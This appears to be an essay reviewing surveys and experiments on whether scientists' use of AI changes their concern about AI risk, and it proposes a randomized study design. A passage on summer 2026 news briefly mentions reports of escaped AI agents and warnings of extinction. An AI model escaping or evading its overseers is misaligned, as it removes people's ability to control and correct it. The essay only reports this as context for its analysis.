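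The samples differ too. The German survey went to employers' entire staffs. Nature posted its poll on its website, on social media and in its newsletter, where people with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to click on it. The German researchers also answered three months before Terence Tao compared an OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student, so their opinions are about systems that could do very little research.

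How often someone uses AI is a crude measure of exposure. The German team showed respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. A prompt passed if, in at least one of ten attempts, the model gave the right answer or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21% of researchers wrote a prompt that passed. Someone who uses AI daily but writes poor prompts may get results that reflect their prompting more than the model's abilities.

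### Sociologists who use AI and still worry about it

*Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these surveys for this question because it covered specific worries and compared them by frequency of use. It received 433 replies between January and June 2025 from researchers who had published in any of 50 sociology journals. The response rate was about 24% among those who had published computational papers and 11% among the rest.

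Respondents were asked "how often do you use GenAI in your research practices?", with ChatGPT and Copilot among the examples. They then rated their concern about nine costs and consequences, including harm to society and the environment, poor information, loss of privacy and large technology companies' control over the tools. On average, they rated seven of the nine between "concerned" and "very concerned". Alvero and colleagues found no strong pattern in these ratings by frequency of use. Only 4.5% of respondents agreed that they could trust what generative AI produces, and trust was low regardless of how often respondents used the tools.

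But when asked whether generative AI would have a net positive effect on their field within two or three years, people who used AI at least weekly were neutral or mildly agreed, while less frequent users mildly disagreed. Frequent users were therefore more positive, as users were in Germany, but about as concerned as the others. These views are compatible, since a sociologist can expect AI to help her discipline overall and still worry about electricity use and the power of Google.

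Respondents who were more familiar with generative AI trusted it slightly more. Alvero and colleagues scored respondents from 3 to 15 by adding up their answers on how familiar they were with generative AI, how well they understood it and how confident they felt using it. In the simplest version of the analysis, each extra point was associated with 0.078 points more trust on a five-point scale. They call this very small, though it adds up to nearly one point of trust between the lowest and highest scores. Even so, hardly anyone trusted the output. One respondent treats generative AI as an "inexperienced, mediocre RA" (research assistant) and gives it only simple jobs that are easy to check. Staff at Argonne used their chatbot in much the same way in 2024.

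The sociologists mainly used AI to revise, summarise or translate their own writing, and at each stage of research the largest group never used it. A sociologist who has AI correct her grammar every day learns little about whether a model could do sociology, and even less about whether people could lose control of one. The survey therefore can't show what happens to a scientist's concern when she watches a model solve a problem she cares about.

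Other surveys measure concern only as a reason for not using AI more. PolicyViz (2026) reports on a survey of members of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, an American research society. Eighty per cent of respondents named accuracy, reliability or usefulness as a barrier to using AI more, and at least 60% named data privacy and ethics. Nearly two-thirds had little or no formal training with the tools. As in the Argonne survey, respondents had little opportunity to mention wider dangers.

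### Early-career mathematicians

By autumn 2026, early-career mathematicians had certainly seen models solve problems they cared about. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) contains answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October, starting nine days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. The paper gives no response rate. According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, about 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and many of them use AI in their daily work to find papers, edit their writing or check for mathematical errors.

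The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* gives the main results:

| Question | Worse or negative | Better or positive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do mathematical research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

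If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and six would be very happy. Aaj Tak also reports that 69% worry about research funding moving from universities to private AI companies, and 59% about whether mathematics will still be a rewarding career in ten years. These are all professional risks. Respondents reported how their chances of staying had changed, not that they had decided to leave, though The Algorithmic Bridge takes the results as a sign that the field is dying. Few respondents can have taken account of the hundreds of solutions OpenAI announced on 6 October, two days before the survey closed.

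Three years earlier, Nature (2023) surveyed postdocs in June and July, and 67% said AI had not changed their daily work or career plans. Of those with jobs, 31% used chatbots, and 17% of these users did so daily, or about 5% of the employed postdocs. The postdocs came from many fields, while most of the 2026 respondents were students in one field, so the two surveys don't measure a change in the same group. Mathematics may also have changed faster than other fields.

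Brandenberger and colleagues do not break down worries by how much people use AI, but the written answers describe several combinations of use and worry. One respondent now gets more done, works on several projects at once, and spends more time on the big picture. The same person expects AI to overtake them at that too within a year or so, and is "much more pessimistic about the future" as a result. In this retrospective account, using AI raised the respondent's judgement of its capability, which in turn raised a professional worry.

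Another respondent gave a model a toy lemma of the kind models are supposed to handle well. The model correctly classified the lemma as true, but its proof was faulty and it couldn't produce the promised references. The respondent called the exercise a complete waste of time and money. They still worried about their reputation and expected AI to have an outsized influence on their career, because people now assume that every young mathematician uses it.

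A third respondent does not use AI and has become afraid to share work in progress after seeing AI results overtake collaborators' papers. Another would strongly prefer never to use AI but feels pressure to keep up with mathematicians who do. In both cases other people's use of AI caused the worry, and in the second case the worry was pushing the mathematician towards using it.

One programmer among them reported that AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, and that "the feeling of losing control is depressing sometimes". The AI was making choices the programmer hadn't thought about and producing more code than they could review, which is very different from loss of control in the AI safety sense.

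Some respondents fear extinction. At least six of the published answers mention it or everyone dying. One respondent compares a mathematician who worries about research careers to a dinosaur worried that the incoming meteor's shadow will spoil a trip to the beach. Another finds it hard to worry about whether mathematics will be rewarding in ten years when there might be nobody left to do it. None of these six respondents says that using a model led to this fear. The person who gives the clearest reason cites the beliefs of "informed and thoughtful people", and another cites "the trends". Two others mention extinction but set it aside to write about something else.

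We can't tell from six answers how common the fear is, because people chose whether to write anything and what to write about. But the answers show that some young mathematicians, unlike a working group drafting a declaration, will bring up extinction when they have the space. They also show that worry about catastrophe can make a person seem less worried about mathematics. One respondent felt strange ticking any concern on the list except the last, which seems to have been about AI safety, because the others looked so small in comparison.

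One respondent complained that the survey had no question about AI's competence, and described AI as "deeply incompetent at original research". Without such a question, the survey can't show whether the respondents who think most highly of the models are also the most worried. Another respondent had never considered misinformation or military contracts when using AI for research until they read the question about them. They planned to do so more often, which means the survey changed their level of concern as well as measuring it.

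### Repeated surveys by Wiley and Elsevier

If using AI makes scientists more worried, worry should rise as use spreads. Two editions of a survey by the publisher Wiley allow a comparison over time. *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) reports 4,946 responses from August and September 2024, and *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, Wiley's announcement of the next edition, reports 2,430 from August 2025.

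| Share of researchers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their research | 45% | 62% |
| Worry about inaccuracy and hallucinations (invented content) | 51% | 64% |
| Worry about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |

The first two rows come from Futurism and the third from Knowledgespeak. The 45% is less reliable than it looks, because The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that it is based on the first 1,043 respondents.

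Wiley thinks the two trends are connected. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* says that hands-on experience "has bred more informed caution". That is plausible, and it fits the virology trial, in which novices thought less of AI's help after eight weeks with it. But the share of researchers using AI rose by 17 points, and the share worried about inaccuracy rose by 13. If only the new users had changed their minds, about three in four of them (13/17) would have had to become worried within a year. It is more likely that existing users also became more worried, that some people who never used AI did, or that the two samples were different to start with.

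The figures can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't track individual researchers. A net rise of 13 points could mean that 13% of researchers became worried and nobody stopped worrying, or that 30% became worried and 17% stopped. To measure how individuals changed, Wiley would have to survey the same researchers in both years and match their answers. Wiley also has a commercial interest in its interpretation. It tells readers that 73% of researchers look to publishers for guidelines on AI, and it sells services to researchers who want that help.

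Researchers' falling opinion of AI's abilities is another reason not to treat these results as evidence of growing fear. In 2024 they believed that AI already outperformed humans in more than half of the potential uses Wiley listed. In 2025 they believed this of less than a third, even though the models had improved. Worry about invented content is partly the same judgement, since a person who catches a model inventing references will both rate it lower and worry more about its mistakes. If anything, a lower opinion of the models' abilities is a reason to consider catastrophe less likely.

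By August 2025, the average researcher in Wiley's surveys had moved in the opposite direction from Gowers and Knuth. Data collection for that edition ended just before the models began to contribute key steps to published proofs, so a mathematician's impression in August 2025 might have changed by the following spring.

The publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers by email in August and September 2025 and weighted the results by region. Its report, *Researcher of the Future*, found that 58% had used AI tools for work, compared with 37% in 2024. They used them most often to find and summarise the latest research. Elsevier reports both optimism about AI's potential and concern about preparedness and governance, and 45% of researchers felt undertrained. Feeling undertrained is at least as much a complaint about employers as about AI, and training would relieve it without making the models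 safer.

Wiley and Elsevier report different figures for how many researchers use AI. Wiley's headline figure for August 2025 is 84% and its figure for research use is 62%, while Elsevier's figure for use at work, from almost the same time, is 58%. A scientist who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday may count as a user in one survey and not in another. Anyone comparing the concerns of "users" across surveys needs to know whom each survey counts as a user.

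Interviewing the same people over several years could come closer to showing how individuals change. The Harbingers project has studied early-career researchers for a decade, and *Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026) draws on its last two rounds, from the past two years. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) describes the 2025 round, which interviewed more than 60 researchers in six countries. They were a convenience sample, chosen because the team could easily reach them, and the questions about AI concerned its effect on their work and careers. Such a project could record in detail how one chemist's use of AI and worries about it change together, but 60 people are too few to show how typical she is.

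### Surveys that ask about catastrophe

None of the results above relates scientists' use of AI to the probability they give to a catastrophe. The German question about risks and opportunities for society might cover extinction, but it also covers unemployment and fake news. Nature asked for an overall feeling. The biologists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panels gave probabilities for a deadly epidemic, but the institute varied the AI abilities they were told to assume, not how much they used AI.

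Surveys about AI catastrophe have mostly been sent to AI researchers rather than scientists in other fields, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 people's answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and only a small fraction were about existential risk. But asking people what worries them most reveals little about their other worries. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, and is certain that people will misuse AI next year, could sensibly name misuse.

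Other organisers have asked about extreme outcomes directly, and critics think that distorts the answers in the other direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to one such survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions. For some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher expects.

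In the two-factor formula, the answer to a question with that assumption is something like P(D|C), the chance of catastrophe given expert-level AI. The question is reasonable as long as nobody reports the answer as the total risk. Dietterich's refusal also left the survey with one fewer sceptical answer. If many sceptics refused, the survey would overstate the profession's concern.

Experts' concern might also depend on how well they know ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. Knowing these ideas is different from using the models. Olle Häggström knew the arguments years before there were frontier models to use, while a heavy user of coding agents may never have come across them. If the experts who knew the ideas best were also the most concerned, the arguments might have persuaded them, or they might have sought out the arguments because they were already worried. Either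 way, the finding would not show how a year of using a frontier model changes a biologist's view of AI risk.

The table shows what evidence each survey of scientists can provide on the association between AI use and concern about AI risk. Only two of the surveys compare users with other respondents, and both date from before frontier models could take part in research.

| Survey | Group and date | Measure of use | Risk or attitude measured | Direction of the association |
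|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | 6,215 researchers in Germany, June 2024 | Use of any AI tool | Effects on research quality, skills and society | Users more positive |
| Alvero and colleagues | 433 authors in sociology journals, January–June 2025 | Generative AI in research, at least weekly or less | Social, environmental, privacy and quality concerns; hope for the field | No strong pattern for concern; weekly users somewhat more hopeful |
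| Nature | 1,907 scientists, open poll, June 2026 | Frequency of any AI tool in research | General feeling about AI | Totals fit either direction |
| Wiley | 4,946 researchers in 2024, 2,430 in 2025 | Share using AI in research | Inaccuracy, privacy and security | Use and concern both rose, but in separate samples |
| Elsevier | 3,234 researchers, August–September 2025 | Share who have used AI for work | Training and governance | Unclear; use rose from 2024 |
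| PolicyViz | Policy researchers, 2026 | Wish to expand use | Accuracy, privacy and ethics as barriers | Unclear |
| Brandenberger and colleagues | 268 early-career mathematicians, September–October 2026 | Ways of using AI | Careers, motivation and the health of the field | Not compared |

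## Whether use causes the difference in concern

People who use AI regularly tend to be less worried about it than people who don't. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and 70% said they were worried about the potential risks of chatbots. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, the odds of being worried (the number who were worried divided by the number who weren't) were about a third of the odds among everyone else. The gap remained after Enock and Margetts adjusted for age, gender, education and politics.

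It is tempting to conclude that using a chatbot calms people down. But calm people may simply be more willing to use one.

### How selection can hide an effect

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists who have never used AI, 400 are concerned about it. Then 40% of the concerned scientists and 70% of the other 600 start using it.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 160 | 240 |
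| Not concerned | 420 | 180 |
| Share concerned | 28% | 57% |

Non-users are twice as likely as users to be concerned, although using AI changed nobody's mind.

Now suppose instead that using AI makes a tenth of the 420 unconcerned users concerned. That adds 42 people, bringing the total to 202 of the 580 users, or 35%. Users would still be much less concerned than non-users, even though everyone who changed their mind became more concerned. For the two groups to have equal shares of concerned people, use would have to change the minds of about 41% of the unconcerned users.

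The odds of concern among users are 0.29 times those among non-users in the first case, and 0.40 times in the second. Enock and Margetts's figure for Britain, 0.35, lies between the two. So a result like theirs could appear whether using AI reassures people, alarms them or has no effect on their concern. They could adjust for respondents' age and politics, but not for how worried respondents were before they started using AI, because the survey was taken only once.

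The example assumes that worry keeps people away from AI, which may be only partly true of scientists. In a German survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, the obstacles researchers named most often were legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a shortage of suitable tools (16.6%). But users can differ from non-users in other ways that affect worry. For example, women were less familiar with AI tools than men in the German survey and more worried than men in the British one. If both are true of scientists, a comparison that ignores gender will make users look calmer.

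Users may also know less about AI than one would expect. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) combined data from many countries with six further studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity, did not explain the result.

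Tully and colleagues studied consumers, whose reasons for using AI differ from those of a mathematician who checks lemmas with a model. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that users are better informed than non-users. It also suggests that people could lose some of their awe as they learn how AI works. A scientist who is amazed by a model in her first month might see it as a fairly ordinary tool by her twelfth, so surveys taken in those two months could find different attitudes.

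### Worried people who start using AI

Worry can also lead people to use AI. Kevin Esvelt was worried about engineered pandemics before he tested any chatbots. If a survey found that biologists who test models are unusually worried, he would contribute to that result even though testing didn't cause his initial worry. Fear of falling behind also led some early-career mathematicians to use AI, though this effect was milder.

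If worry instead made scientists more likely to use AI, users would be more concerned than non-users. Suppose 70% of the 400 concerned scientists in the example take up AI and only 40% of the others do. Then 54% of users and 25% of non-users are concerned, again without anyone changing their mind. Worry surely leads some scientists to use AI and others to avoid it, and the two responses may be common in different fields. A biosecurity researcher can use a model to investigate her fear, but someone who fears for the future of mathematics may prefer not to use one.

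### The news of summer 2026

A scientist who grew more worried while using a model may have done so for some other reason. There were many such reasons between July and September 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, the reports of other escaped agents, and Anthropic's warning about biological weapons research with Claude. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone. On 13 September the consumer technology site Tom's Guide wrote in *How AI 'Could kill us all'* that "suddenly, everyone is talking about AI killing us".

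Scientists who had never used a chatbot could read all of this news too. If it alarmed a fifth of the unconcerned users and a fifth of the unconcerned non-users in the first example, concern would rise from 28% to 42% among users and from 57% to 66% among non-users. Someone who had followed only the users would attribute the 14-point rise to their use of AI, although the news caused all of it.

Tracking both groups and subtracting one group's change in concern from the other's helps, but it doesn't establish whether use causes the difference. Users' concern rose about 6 points more than non-users' only because more users were unconcerned at the start, so the news could alarm more of them.

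In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that public acceptance of AI had fallen. By the second survey, some respondents had started using ChatGPT, but all had lived through about two years of headlines about it.

Hearing an argument can quickly change people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reports that the 89 people who answered both before and after an event at Harvard raised their probability of an AI catastrophe by an average of 6 percentage points. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. The respondents had chosen to attend,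 and some of the effect may have worn off by the following week. Still, a scientist who tries a new model in the same month that she first hears the case for catastrophe may not be able to tell from memory which of the two changed her mind.

News about AI and a scientist's own use of it could also raise her concern together, even if neither would have been enough alone. A physicist who has left an agent running overnight may believe a report of escaped agents much more readily than a colleague who has only used a chatbot to correct her English.

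### Whose accounts reach the public

Personal accounts at least include the scientist's own explanation, but the ones that reach the public are unrepresentative, because surprises make better stories than disappointments. Suppose that 1,000 scientists test a new model and it astonishes 100 of them. If 30% of the astonished scientists write about it and 1% of the others do, 30 of the 39 accounts will describe astonishment. A reader would think that about three in four scientists had been astonished, when only one in ten had.

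AI companies also decide who sees unreleased models and on what terms, such as the confidentiality agreement that binds David Relman. They can pay scientists for their accounts, as Anthropic paid Matt von Hippel. They can choose which scientists to approach, and readers don't hear from the others.

Some of the scientists who give these accounts later take jobs in the AI industry, or announce that they will, as Ken Ono and Jacob Tsimerman did. Ono is optimistic about AI and Tsimerman fears extinction, so these jobs don't bias accounts in only one direction. But both have a reason to say that AI is extremely important. A scientist who tried the same models and decided they didn't matter much would have had no reason to change jobs, and reporters probably wouldn't have contacted her.

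### Experiments that assign people to use AI

Random assignment accounts for both selection and the news, because chance decides who uses the model and both groups live through the same events. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were to improve a rude and badly spelled work email, judge which of two texts about universal basic income was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The session took a median of 28 minutes.

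Afterwards, everyone said whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI and how likely they thought they were to lose their job in the next five years.

| Agree, or think it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
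| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me in my job | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| I will lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2% | 9.4% |

Half an hour with ChatGPT lowered the share of participants who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4 to 16. The differences in their views about jobs were small enough to be due to chance. Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that users would fear more for their jobs and be more negative about AI, so the drop in concern went against their prediction.

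This is the best evidence that using AI can itself make people less worried. The worry seems to be about catastrophic risk, though a respondent might have been thinking of mass unemployment or fake news as a threat to humanity. This evidence also means that British users may seem less worried partly because less worried people are more likely to use AI, and partly because using it reduced their worry.

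The experiment doesn't show why the participants who used ChatGPT became less worried. Most of them found it useful, and liking a tool can make it seem safer. That would be an error about P(D|C), the chance of catastrophe if expert-level AI arrives. Alternatively, they may have read that AI might end civilisation, then used it for everyday tasks such as editing an email, and concluded that the danger was further off than they had thought. That would be a change in P(C), the chance that expert-level AI arrives. The participants didn't answer a question about what AI would be able to do in future, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

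The second explanation would not apply to Timothy Gowers, who watched a model write a chapter of a PhD thesis. The study's tasks were nothing like research, its participants weren't chosen for being scientists, and the models of July 2023 were far weaker than today's. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also makes the point about timing, and adds that people may feel their jobs are more at risk as AI becomes more powerful. But having a degree did not seem to weaken the effect. ChatGPT lowered agreement that AI is a serious threat by about 12 points among participants with a degree, who made up about four-fifths of the sample, and by 7 points among the rest, though that difference could be chance.

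The effect of using a model also depends on how people use it. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) gave people three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Use alone made them more accepting of AI, but the effect was larger when they explored what ChatGPT could do, with some guidance, than when they used it to get something done. Exploring also encouraged the idea that technology will solve all major problems, including what Flaßhoff and colleagues call uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

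In that experiment, participants came to think more highly of AI's future abilities and became more comfortable with it. Many mathematicians have also come to think more highly of its abilities, but have become less comfortable with it. The obvious difference is that the participants did not watch ChatGPT do the work they had trained for. In the virology trial, using the models lowered the novices' opinion of them. Assigned use can therefore raise or lower people's opinion of a model's abilities, depending on whether the model is good at the task.

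### Studies that follow the same people

A panel study surveys the same people several times, so it can measure how each person changes, but it can't establish what caused the change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people over more than a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, but both their positive and negative attitudes toward it were weaker by the end. Their average score for positive attitudes went from 3.84 to 3.90 and then to 3.65, and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.54 and then to 3.17. AI seems to have become a normal part of their lives.

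These people were slightly more negative about AI at the second date than at the first, but by the third they were clearly less negative than at the start. Measurements from only the first two dates would have missed this reversal. An experiment like Haslberger and colleagues', which measured attitudes a few minutes after the tasks, could easily record a feeling that doesn't last.

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a US state transport department. Staff picked their concerns from a list before and after the trial. The share who worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46% among those whose engagement with Copilot held steady or improved, and from 67% to 33% among those whose engagement declined. Worry about privacy also fell, but worry about job skills and changes in working practices rose.

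If their concerns are matched to the risks scientists face, the office workers at a transport department came to see one kind of research-quality risk as smaller and a professional risk as larger. Gowers's worries changed in the same two ways. These workers don't do research, and the published concerns don't include catastrophe, but the pattern is a good reason to ask scientists about each risk separately.

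### The AI Jam Sessions

American government scientists came close to providing much better evidence. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 of them at nine national laboratories spent a day using AI models on research problems. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. The scientists used OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3-mini, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) says they also used Anthropic's models.

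No other study of scientists has involved hands-on exposure on this scale. But Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* gives the aim as gathering data on how well the models performed on realistic research tasks. OpenAI's account includes no measure of the scientists' views on AI or its risks, either before or after the session.

*EAIRA* (2025) reports researchers' opinions from a smaller session that Argonne held on 1 November 2024, when they brought their own scientific problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers recorded 180 conversations. Half of them thought the model's solutions were strong or exceptional, and 51% compared it to a PhD student or a postdoc, but only 21% thought its solutions were notably novel. 82% called such models very important or critical to their team's success. These are all judgements of capability or usefulness,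 given after the session, so they don't show whether a researcher had arrived with a lower opinion or left with a new worry.

The terms of the February session also limit what outsiders can learn from it. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2025), the participating government laboratories and AI companies must review any publication based on the collected data for a period after the event, and they may not share the data outside the group. Such terms are normal when the data could include unpublished research, but they give the companies a say in which results appear. Meanwhile, the public has mostly had individual impressions. For example, Plata and Yazak, in *It's Time to Jam*, quote a Brookhaven scientist who found ChatGPT good at small pieces of code "with the caveat that it sometimes makes mistakes".

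### A study that could separate the explanations

In a better study, each scientist would first estimate the probability that AI will match human experts at nearly all intellectual work by, say, 2040, and the probability of catastrophe if it does. Scientists would also give separate estimates for research-quality, professional and misuse risks in their own fields. They would make all these estimates before learning which group they were in.

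Chance would then put the scientists in one of four groups for about three months:

- One would use the best available model on unsolved problems from their own research.
- Another would do the same with a model about a year older.
- A third would only read about results, including the failures, from scientists in their own field who were using the best model.
- The last would carry on as usual and get the best model when the study ended.

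Both user groups would have the same amount of contact with AI, but the group given the older model would see less ability. If scientists' judgements of AI's risk follow from their judgements of its capability, the group with the better model should change its views of risk more. The reading group would show whether scientists have to see a result on their own problem for it to affect them. In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger describe a similar experiment for the general public. They plan to show 3,000 people in each of two countries, the United States and Germany, videos of either expert predictions or a simulated encounter with an AI co-worker, and to compare the effects on their views of social policy.

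Few scientists in 2026 have never used AI, and it would be unfair to ask the last group to give up tools their competitors have. That group could keep whatever they already use, so the study would measure the effect of additional, deeper exposure. Haslberger and colleagues similarly recruited only people who already had accounts. Some scientists would ignore their instructions, but the analysis should still keep them in their original groups, because moving them would bring back the selection effect.

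A study would need about 370 scientists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment (48.8% against 38.6%). With four groups, it would need just under 1,500 scientists, about as many as attended the February 2025 session. Detecting half that difference would require more than 1,500 in each group, although recording everyone's beliefs beforehand would reduce the number considerably.

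Numerical estimates alone could also fail to show a change in how scientists think. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test of a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. Of the 32 participants whose ratings of trust in chatbots stayed the same, 19 said they had become more cautious or critical. One explained that her trust was still fairly high but she was more aware of when an answer needed a second look. A scientist could likewise leave her estimate at 5% but think about the danger quite differently, so the study should collect written explanations of the answers.

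Finally, the researchers should survey everyone again after six months and after a year, since the 114 people in the panel study changed direction between the second and third dates. By then the last group would have had the best model for some time, so the later surveys could show only whether the changes in the other groups lasted.

The table sets out the main possible results at the end of the three months.

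| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| P(C) and the overall risk estimate rise most with the best model, and P(D\|C) hardly moves | Use makes scientists more worried because they see what the models can do |
| P(C) rises with use, but P(D\|C) falls enough to cancel it out | Use impresses scientists and reassures them at the same time |
| Readers change as much as users of the best model, and more than the last group | Knowing the results matters, and personal use adds little |
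| All four groups change by the same amount | The news, or something else they all experienced |
| No group changes, but those who already used AI most were calmer at the start | Selection |
| Only the estimates of professional and research-quality risk change | Scientists draw conclusions about their own work and stop there |

The second result would be the easiest to misread, because researchers who asked only about overall risk would report that using a frontier model had no effect.
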